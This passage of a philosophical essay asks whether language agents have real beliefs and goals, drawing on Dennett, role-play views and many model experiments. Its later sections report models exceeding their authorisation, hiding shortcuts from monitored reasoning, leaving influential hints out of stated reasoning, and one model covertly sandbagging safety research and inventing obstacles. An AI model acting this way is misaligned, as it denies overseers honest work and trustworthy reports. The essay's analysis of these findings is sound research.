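Keshet's description of training is also out of date for many models. He writes that during training a model always receives the true preceding text, never its own output, and samples only afterwards. This is true of base models, but reinforcement learning trains a model on its own sampled attempts. Sampling then plays much the same role as the exploratory pecking of Dretske's bird, which had to try the red pellets before it could learn to prefer them.

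The stronger part of Keshet's argument is about ownership. A model may write that people should keep their promises, and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two claims or treat either as binding. People contradict themselves too, but when confronted, they may give up one of the claims or feel ashamed. Researchers could show a model both of its answers and test whether it revises one and sticks to the revision in later tasks. Even if it did, Keshet would probably not accept this as proof of ownership, because he thinks a model can simulate reasoning without taking any stance. His argument then depends on intrinsic intentionality, for which he relies on Searle and Harnad.

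Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, a language agent might still act. We don't hold a cat morally responsible for the glass it pushes off the table, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think it is up to the cat whether to push it.

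## Is agency only something observers attribute to prompted behaviour?

People say that a language agent booked the 7.10 because it wanted to get the user to Vienna. They also say that water wants to run downhill, without thinking that the water has an aim. If talk about the agent's aims is also only a convenient way of speaking, then the agent has no aims, and it makes no sense to ask where they came from or what the agent has at stake. Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when such talk is more than a convenient way of speaking.

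### Predicting a chess program

Dennett distinguished three "stances" for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a chess program uses the laws of physics and the state of the computer's circuits. Someone who takes the design stance assumes the program works as its designers intended, so clicking "undo" will take back the last move. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the program as if it had beliefs and desires, and works out what it would be rational for it to do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) repeats Dennett's point that saying the program "wants" to protect its queen is often more practical than describing what its circuits are doing.

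Dennett didn't think observers could attribute whatever they liked. He imagined Martians who know all of physics and can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares by telephone. The broker could have placed the same order with many other movements, and the market would have reacted in the same way. Martians who didn't notice this would have missed what Dennett called a real pattern. According to *Real Patterns* (1991), a pattern is real if it lets us describe data more briefly than by listing them item by item, even if the description gets a few items wrong. "It is trying to get the user to Vienna by noon" is such a description. It covers the search, the choice of the 7.10 and the payment, and it lets us predict roughly what the agent would do if the 7.10 were full.

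So an attribution can be easy to make and still be bad. Freire and colleagues mention a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of triangles and circles and described pursuit, conflict and escape. Early users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, credited it with understanding and empathy because of superficial cues in its replies. Someone who predicted its next reply by assuming it understood the conversation would soon have been wrong.

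### Fiction, definition or evidence

Even if the intentional stance predicts the booking agent's behaviour well, it is unclear what this success shows. Freire and colleagues treat the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what the system is like. On this reading, agency may be a useful fiction. "The agent wants to reach Vienna" would then be like "the sun is going down", which people say without meaning it literally.

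Dennett himself often claimed more. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote him as saying that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". If he and other interpretationists are right, there is nothing further to discover about whether a system is a believer once the explanation works.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adopts Dennett's method but not this conclusion. For List, a good explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is evidence that a system is an agent but doesn't make it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability. We could therefore be wrong about a system that we had explained very well, for instance if it turned out to be a puppet on strings. An interpretationist would find it harder to say what our mistake was, and on the useful-fiction view there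 was nothing to be mistaken about.

The useful-fiction view is hard to confine to machines. List points out that a person is also a physical system, and that a neuroscientist could describe what happens in that person's brain without mentioning goals. We still explain how people vote by what they want, and a description of their neurons doesn't make that explanation false. So being able to describe a language agent as arithmetic doesn't show that its goals are fictional. Anyone who thinks people's goals are real but language agents' goals are fictional needs to point to some other difference between them, such as consciousness.

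Interpretationism has the opposite problem, because it seems to attribute beliefs to too many things. A thermometer behaves as if it believed that the room was at 20 degrees. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a pure form of the view, on which such an interpretation is enough, from a supplemented form, which adds conditions. Dennett's condition is that the attribution must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or as an artefact (the design stance) would. The thermometer fails this condition, because the expansion of the liquid explains everything it does. The party planner in Smallville does better. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal of a Valentine's Day party, little connects the many conversations it has in a day. An engineer could reply that the design stance works here too, since the goal is written in the agent's memory file. But to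 predict the conversations, she would have to read the goal and ask what someone who wanted a party would do.

List defines an intentional agent as something that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how things are to become. This definition is fairly undemanding, and List thinks we have good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents under it. It also means that research on a model's internal states could count for or against its agency, whatever its behaviour looks like.

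### One model on both sides of a sale

Suppose Ana is selling a used car to Bo, and both leave the haggling to language agents that run on the same model. Ana's agent is prompted to get the highest price it can, and Bo's to get the lowest. We can predict both agents well by taking the intentional stance, but we have to attribute opposite goals to them, and if Ana and Bo swapped prompts, those goals would swap too. The model seems to have no goal of its own concerning the car, and the agents' goals seem to come entirely from the prompts.

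This shows that the model itself doesn't want a high price, but one of the agents still could. Identical twins could haggle over a car just as hard despite having the same genes, and we would explain the difference between them by what had happened to each of them. The two agents likewise share a model but have different histories, although an agent's history may consist only of its prompt.

The claim that the agents have goals is harder to defend if we imagine one model writing the whole negotiation as a scene in a play. Readers can predict each character's lines from what that character wants, even though a single run of the model produces the seller's lines as readily as the buyer's. If the seller in the play has only a character's goals, perhaps Ana's agent is also only playing a character.

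### Twenty questions

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) defend a view of this kind. A chatbot's software puts hidden text before the conversation, typically a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The model then continues the text as such an assistant plausibly would. The paper calls the model, together with sampling and an interface, a simulator, and the characters it produces simulacra. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but in their view the simulator has none, and there is no true voice behind the parts it plays. They compare the simulator to a performer in improvised theatre because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some out.

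Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and sticks to it while the other asks questions. They argue that a chatbot only generates answers that fit its earlier ones, so many objects remain possible until it names one. Suppose the user gives up and the chatbot names a teapot. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a bell instead, which fits the earlier answers just as well. A player who had thought of an object at the start would name the same one both times.

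They were writing about base models, and they noted that a chatbot could easily overcome this by recording an object in a hidden monologue. Later tests on newer models support them on both points. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had four models think of a secret word while a program guessed letters. After four turns they made several copies of the conversation. In the first copy they asked for the word. In the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the game so far, and one was the word the model had just revealed. A model passed if it confirmed its own word and no other. With only the visible conversation, the models passed in 2% to 12% of games. When they could also draw on their private reasoning from earlier turns, they passed in 82% to 98%. They did about as well, passing in 76% to 100%, with a short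 private note that they rewrote after each turn.

Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, explain why hidden notes matter. The numbers a model computes depend only on its fixed settings and the text of the conversation. Chance enters only when the software draws a token, so a random choice that never becomes a token leaves no trace. Baldelli and colleagues go further and offer a proof that no system restricted to the visible conversation can both keep its word secret and answer consistently. The proof assumes that the system could have chosen different words after the same opening. A system that always chose "elephant" in Hangman could work out its word again at every turn without notes, but the models in the experiment evidently didn't do this reliably.

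In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played a similar game with ChatGPT's voice mode, which had to think of a five-digit number and say how many digits of each guess were right. In all five games it claimed to have picked a number, then contradicted itself by the seventh turn. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when that was the next guess, it replied that only two digits were in the right place. In four games, the number it gave at the end didn't fit its earlier answers, and in the other it said it had forgotten the number. Five games with one product are a small sample, but the results go against Shanahan and colleagues' expectation that a chatbot would at least stay consistent with its earlier answers.

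Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated a host that never picks a number but always gives an answer consistent with at least one remaining number. A sensible guesser needed an average of 5.92 guesses against both this host and an honest one. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching games, although only the honest host had chosen a number. An interpretationist therefore has to consider both what a system actually does and what it would have done if someone had replayed the last turn.

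These tests don't show that a chatbot isn't an agent. A person who makes up her answers at twenty questions is still an agent, because she is cheating and only an agent can cheat. The tests show that some chatbots have no private place to keep a decision, and this varies between products. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default. The comparison between a secret object and a goal is also weak for language agents. Nothing in the conversation records the secret object, whereas Ana asks for a high price in her prompt, and the model receives that request again before it writes each email.

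### What would the agent be?

If something is haggling on Ana's behalf, we should be able to say what it is. The model's weights (its numerical settings) are a poor candidate, because Bo's agent has the same ones and they do nothing until somebody runs them. A single conversation is more promising, because it has its own history and can have its own goal. But a user can regenerate a reply and continue from both versions, which turns one conversation into two. If the two lead to different deals, we have no more reason to call one the original than the other. The character of a hard bargainer doesn't split in this way, because the same character can appear in many conversations. But because it is shared, the character can't be what sent Ana's particular email at a quarter past nine.

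The remaining candidate is the whole language agent, including its prompt, notes and tools. List similarly thinks that free will in an AI would belong to the system as a whole, rather than to the computer or the software, just as a person has free will and her brain does not. This seems right for Ana's agent. If it noted on Monday that Bo needs the car by the weekend, and holds out for more money on Tuesday, the note is part of the reason. Oddly, though, if the provider replaced the model overnight and kept the prompt and the notes, the same agent would presumably go on haggling in the morning with a different network inside it. In this respect it would be more like a football club, which can survive the replacement of all its players, than like an animal, which can't survive the replacement of its brain.

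At the opposite extreme from the sceptics, Cappelen and Dever call ChatGPT a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent. They argue, as Freire and colleagues report, that the impression of talking to an agent soon disappears with ELIZA but persists with current models. Freire and colleagues answer that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. That might be so, but if we disregarded performance altogether for that reason, we would also lose much of our evidence about each other. A more pressing difficulty is that ChatGPT takes part in an enormous number of conversations at once, and calling it an agent leaves open whether there is one agent or many.

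### Marionettes and detectives

An audience can explain a marionette's bow by saying that it wants applause. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini allow for forms of interpretationism that require more than a good interpretation, and the natural way to exclude marionettes is to add a reality requirement: the beliefs and desires that explain a thing's behaviour must be real states of that thing. The marionette fails this requirement because the states that explain its bow are in the puppeteer's head. Sherlock Holmes also fails it. Readers can often predict what Holmes will do from what he believes, but Holmes doesn't exist, so he has no beliefs, and the sentences about him came from what Arthur Conan Doyle had in mind.

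Ana wrote her agent's goal, but she didn't decide that it should answer Bo's offer of 4,000 euros by asking for 4,600. Suppose it asked for that much because one of its internal states registered that Bo had already raised his offer twice. Then the states that explain the email are in the agent, not in someone controlling it. So a prompted model can pass the test that the marionette fails, though whether a given model does depends on its internal states.

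The comparison with Holmes is closer. Perhaps the model works out what a hard bargainer would write, as Conan Doyle worked out what Holmes would deduce. But we can deny that Holmes has beliefs and still explain the text by Conan Doyle's beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the simulator has beliefs or goals, and they allow the character only apparent ones, so nobody is left whose beliefs could explain why the email contained the figure 4,600. They could say that the explanation is purely mechanical, but they would then need to explain why the explanation in terms of goals predicts the emails so well.

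Holmes, being fictional, also can't sell anybody's car, whereas a chatbot that can send email can affect the world. Shanahan and colleagues accept that, for such a chatbot, the distinction between acting for itself and playing the part of something that does "starts to look a little moot".

The play with two characters is different. While writing it, the model may well have states that track what the seller wants. But the same run also writes the buyer's lines, and unless something in that run pushes the price up overall, the wish for a high price exists only in the story.

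### Agents, devices and mice

Several researchers have tried to replace the observer's judgement with a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, let two hypotheses compete. A device responds by a fixed rule to whatever is in front of it, while an agent mostly does what best serves some goal. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

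Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small maze with four balloons in it. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent hypothesis was more than 900 times as likely as the device hypothesis. When it ran in circles, the device hypothesis was much more likely. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device hypothesis was more likely here if an agent could have only one goal, but much less likely if goals could change along the way. The result therefore depends on which hypotheses the observer has thought of and how probable she considers them beforehand. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

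MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Imagine a mouse in the middle of a corridor. It sees cheese at one end and goes towards it 80% of the time. Someone guessing at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5. Someone who supposes that the mouse wants cheese, but isn't perfect at getting it, can give the right direction 0.8. The average gain in log probability is

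0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, which makes sense if the score measures whether the cheese matters to the mouse. But a toy mouse that somebody pulls towards the cheese on a string gets the same score, so the score doesn't distinguish an agent from a marionette.

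Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that tests like Orseau's consider only what a system actually does. A stone may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Their own proposal is that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, the mouse can't see the cheese and the corridor is icy. The mouse ends up where it was heading with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

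0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

The same calculation gives its chances in corridors where someone has changed one of the numbers.

| Corridor | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cheese on the left with a probability of 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mouse slips the other way with a probability of 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A mouse that heads right to get cheese will start heading left in both changed corridors after enough tries to learn about the change, while a clockwork mouse will keep heading right. The toy on the string will change direction only if the person holding the string does, so by this test the agent has to include the person.

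Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat is an agent only in combination with the process that created it. If the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which no longer adapt once training is over.

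Language agents are a less clear case because they can also learn from their prompts. One could tell the agent booking the train to Vienna that the website's "Pay" and "Cancel" buttons have swapped functions. If it then pressed "Cancel" in order to pay, and handled changes that nobody had ever written about equally well, it would pass the test without any change to its weights or help from its developers. The weights alone can't pass, since they can't process any input until they are running. The test therefore supports attributing agency to the running system rather than to the weights.

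In a blog post on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list the ability to take on new goals as one dimension along which a system can be more or less of an agent. Ana's and Bo's agents would swap goals if their owners swapped prompts, and on that view this counts in favour of their agency.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test can be objective. In one of their cases, the mouse's maze contains no cheese. No behaviour there is better than any other for getting cheese, so we can't tell a mouse that is searching for it from one that is just walking about. This is a fair criticism of the predictive score, which would be 0 for both mice. Kenton and colleagues can reply that putting cheese in the maze would reveal the difference.

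Their other objection is that researchers have to choose how specific a goal to test for. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. MacDermott and colleagues accept that agency is relative to the variables in a model. In their example, Mr Jones turns on a sprinkler to keep his grass green. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden. But something can be relative without being a matter of opinion, like the speed of a train. Once we have chosen the variables, it is a fact about Mr Jones whether he would water less if his grass needed less water.

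There may always be some finer distinction that nobody has tested. A booking agent could be trying to get the user to Vienna or only to obtain a booking number, and we could find out which by offering it a number for a train that doesn't run. Other possibilities would remain, but people's goals aren't specified in every detail either. A traveller can want a window seat without ever having considered whether she would still want it if the whole line ran through a tunnel.

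## Do beliefs and goals explain what language agents do?

If a language agent aims to get a user to Vienna by noon, we can say in advance what it should do in situations nobody has tested. Once it has read that the 7.10 train is cancelled, it shouldn't book it. It should choose the same train whether the user writes "by noon" or "before 12". If the railway's website refuses the card, the agent should look for another way to pay. Explaining the agent's behaviour by its beliefs and goals therefore predicts that its choices will fit its information, stay the same when only the wording changes, and adapt when the usual means stop working.

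People don't always act as their beliefs and goals would predict either. Someone who knows that her keys are in her coat may still search the kitchen. A few such failures therefore don't refute the explanation, but frequent failures would give us less reason to believe it.

### Walking into a wall

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a model's moves fit its information in a small text maze. The maze was a nine-by-nine grid with walls, a goal, a locked door on the way to the goal, and a key. At each step, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b received the whole grid and a line stating whether it had the key. It wrote out some reasoning, then chose left, right, up or down. It received no record of earlier steps, but the current input contained everything it needed.

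The researchers used probes to read the model's position, and whether it had the key and the door was open, from its internal states. Separately, they asked it questions such as whether the square to its left was a wall. To estimate what it valued, they worked backwards from its moves, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They gave each state s a value g(s) and assumed that the model tends to move towards states with higher values:

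P(a | s) = exp(g(sₐ)) / Σ exp(g(s_b))

Here sₐ is the state that move a leads to, and the sum runs over all four moves b. They chose the values that made the model's actual moves most probable.

The belief-action gap is the value an agent loses by not making the best move given its estimated beliefs. In an example the researchers made up, the agent could be on any of nine squares. Averaged over those squares, going up is worth 3.95 and going right is worth 2.47, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 1.48. If the agent could find out its square before moving, it could expect 5.34, which is 1.39 more than it could expect from going up without knowing.

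The table gives averages for 3,194 decisions. For the "before" column, the researchers made the model choose without writing any reasoning.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the exact state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the estimated belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning made the moves fit the estimated beliefs better, even though those beliefs became less precise. On states the probes had not been trained on, the probes found the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The second set of probes may have missed information the model still had, because they read only the last three tokens of the reasoning, while the model could also draw on the grid earlier in its input. Mistaken beliefs don't explain the gap between the moves and the estimated beliefs, because it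 was about as large (0.514 before reasoning and 0.288 after) when the researchers counted only decisions where every probe was right.

The estimated values are a weaker part of the study. They predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. A mismatch between the estimated values and the model's moves could therefore mean that the model acted against its values, or that the researchers got its values wrong. However, the internal states contained information about good moves. In a separate maze with four rooms, the same method reached 96.0% accuracy when the researchers fitted it to the best moves, but only 45.4% when they fitted it to the moves the model made.

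In the three clearest failures, the model walked into a wall, but when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. We can't estimate how common this is from three hand-picked cases, and the question may have prompted the model to use information it hadn't used when it moved.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move was one of the best available in 76.7% of these checks. On average, it changed its preference six times before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In 46 decisions, they asked it six questions about the neighbouring walls, the key and the door. Only 14 of 682 changes of preference came with any answer changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six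 answers stayed correct. But it might have switched because of a belief, possibly mistaken, about something the questions didn't cover, such as a dead end five squares away.

### Borrowed reasoning

Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning affects the move. They gave the model the prompt from one decision, followed by the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. Over 396 such pairs, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much they copied. It gave the move it had originally made for that prompt only 0.13 to 0.17.

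Adding a single sentence was often enough to change the model's choice. The researchers inserted a remark that, on a second look at the grid, the model's second choice was the correct move. The model always switched if the probability of the move it eventually made was still below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. A similar sentence that named no move changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

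Editing the internal states had much less effect. A classifier could predict fairly well how decided the model was from the states for the last twelve tokens. But pushing those states along a direction associated with a certain move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. Replacing all twelve tokens' states with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues point out that other edits might work better.

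If a model has the right grid in its input but follows reasoning about a different situation, it isn't making good use of its information. We could still explain its move by a belief if we say that it trusts what it seems to have written earlier, as a traveller might rely on a note in her own handwriting without checking the timetable again. But then the belief comes from the text of the reasoning, and the model can hold it even when the grid contradicts it.

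### Measuring a block only once

An agent can also fail because it doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to achieve a goal stated in the prompt:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, and the model measures well enough to reach 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

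The researchers tested eight models in spring 2025. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but went ahead after one and built a poor tower. A prompt telling the model to "really go for it" improved the results somewhat, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

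Perhaps the models had another goal, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have fine-tuned them to keep their answers short. This could be true, but we need separate evidence for it, because if we add a hidden goal every time an agent underperforms, the explanation stops predicting anything. The researchers also found that roughly the same models scored high on all the tasks, so the scores seem to reflect something stable about the models.

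Some tasks made the model's usual methods fail. In one, software replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still made nearly full use of their abilities. In another, a tower of fifteen blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on other tasks also tended to rebuild more.

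Newer evidence is mixed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that their agent coped well when they changed the grid without making it harder, but that goal-like cues irrelevant to the task could distract it. Okcu and colleagues later used their set-up.

An agent may also adapt by exceeding its authorisation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation with difficult or impossible tasks, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. We would expect something with a goal to look for another route when the permitted one is closed. But Astra's result doesn't show that it pursues goals less, because staying within its authorisation may be one of its goals.

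### Ten lives for one

Goals should also show up as stable preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose one. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Then they fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

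P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

Φ turns the difference into a probability. If x's average utility is one point higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Larger models' choices fitted such utilities better. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x in less than 1% of triples. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the option with the highest utility over 60% of the time.

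Disturbingly, GPT-4o's choices also implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But when Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison for eleven countries with "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose that option every time. When they removed the option, GPT-4o ranked the countries again.

The ten-to-one figure also depends on Mazeika and colleagues' assumption that the utility of saving N lives is a ln N + b, with a and b fitted for each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. A difference of 0.23 gives a rate of about 1.3 if a is 1, but about 10 if a is 0.1. So a slight preference for one country can look like a large difference in value if the model barely responds to the number of lives.

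Adding a neutral option changes what a model can choose, so a different answer isn't necessarily inconsistent. A person who has no preference between two brands of salt may still always take the one on the left when forced to choose. Khan and colleagues' other results are harder to reconcile with stable preferences. In opinion surveys, reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's text as well as its number, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

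Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the match between what models say they value and what they choose also depends on which answers they are allowed to give. Letting models stay neutral when stating their values improved the match, because this removed weak preferences. Letting them abstain from the choices as well lowered the correlation to near zero or made it negative.

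### Choosing the shorter list

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., August 2026) tested 20 models and made them carry out the tasks they chose. For example, a model could choose to alphabetize 20 words or 40, or to write 20 crossword clues or 40. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious tasks than for the creative ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

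More capable models had fewer preference cycles in this study too, but part of the trend came from several models that strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a certain position. When the researchers excluded those models, the trend weakened for questions taken from the website Quora and was no longer statistically significant for work tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that such a model is incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair, but a model that picks an option because of its position doesn't have a preference about the work.

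Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first measured the preferences of seven newer models and could predict 94.4% of the choices they had set aside for testing. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. Three other models compared pairs of texts without being told which outcomes were at stake.

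| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the text from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Added appeal to make an effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve it. The other rows show that the models could do better or worse and that the judges could detect the difference.

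A defender of belief-desire explanations could say that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, just as a person won't work harder for a prize she thinks is fictional, however much she would like it. But harmful outcomes promised by similar imaginary sponsors did lower the quality, so the models didn't simply ignore what the prompt promised. Developers had probably trained models to avoid the harmful causes Zhou and Ackerman chose, and training against harmful requests could explain the weaker work even if the models never considered what the sponsor would do. The simplest reading is that a ranking of outcomes can predict a model's choices very well without being a goal that guides its other work.

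### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Reading a language agent's reasoning may help us work out its goals, because what it writes can influence what it does. In the maze, borrowed reasoning changed the model's moves. But the model usually settled on its move long before the text stated it. In nearly all of the 753 cases where Okcu and colleagues could identify a clear statement of the decision, the preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens earlier. Much of the text after that point didn't change the choice, but that doesn't make the reasoning a sham, since people also make up their minds before they announce a decision.

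A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, the hint explained the answer better than the stated reasons did.

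Training can make this worse. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts 61% less often in its reasoning, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model could avoid the penalty by leaving shortcuts out of what it wrote.

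None of this shows that the models lacked beliefs or goals. A patient may choose a doctor for his confident manner but sincerely say she chose him for his qualifications. We can still explain her choice by what influenced it, and we can do the same for a model that used a hint. But the model's own account isn't reliable enough, so we have to find the reason by changing the hint and seeing whether the answer changes.

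### Safety research and capabilities research

In November 2026, OpenAI reported model behavior that readily leads people to suspect a motive. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when the prompt presented the work as safety research. It completed about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. Staff had also seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol performed essentially the same under both framings.

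Perhaps Astra objected to some of the research and worked badly to hold it back. The weaker work was associated with ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks, like teaching models to evade monitors. Alternatively, training may have linked certain task descriptions with weaker work, much as harmful causes lowered the quality of the essays in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. The description might then have produced both the doubts and the bad work, without one causing the other.

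OpenAI found that the difference grew during reinforcement learning, but didn't find the exact cause. The timing fits both explanations, because training can produce goals as well as associations. Dretske thought his bird pecked at red pellets for a reason, even though it had learned to do so through rewards. A motive explains more than an association only if it correctly predicts what the model does in new situations.

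| New situation | If Astra aims to prevent harm | If the words "safety research" trigger weaker work |
|---|---|---|
| The same objectionable work without those words | Weak work | Normal work |
| Clearly harmless work with those words | Normal work | Weak work |
| Objectionable work where a poor result would cause more harm | Better work | Weak work |

An association could also be subtler than a reaction to two words. If training had linked poor work with anything that resembles a harmful purpose, Astra would behave in the first two situations just as it would if it had the motive. The two explanations predict different behavior in the last situation, where the prompt explains believably that the researchers will use a more dangerous method if this one fails. An agent that works badly to prevent harm would then have a reason to work well, while a model that only reacts to the harmful purpose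 would still do poor work. The reported difference between 10% and 16% fits both explanations, because it compares two ways of presenting the work and doesn't vary the consequences of poor work.
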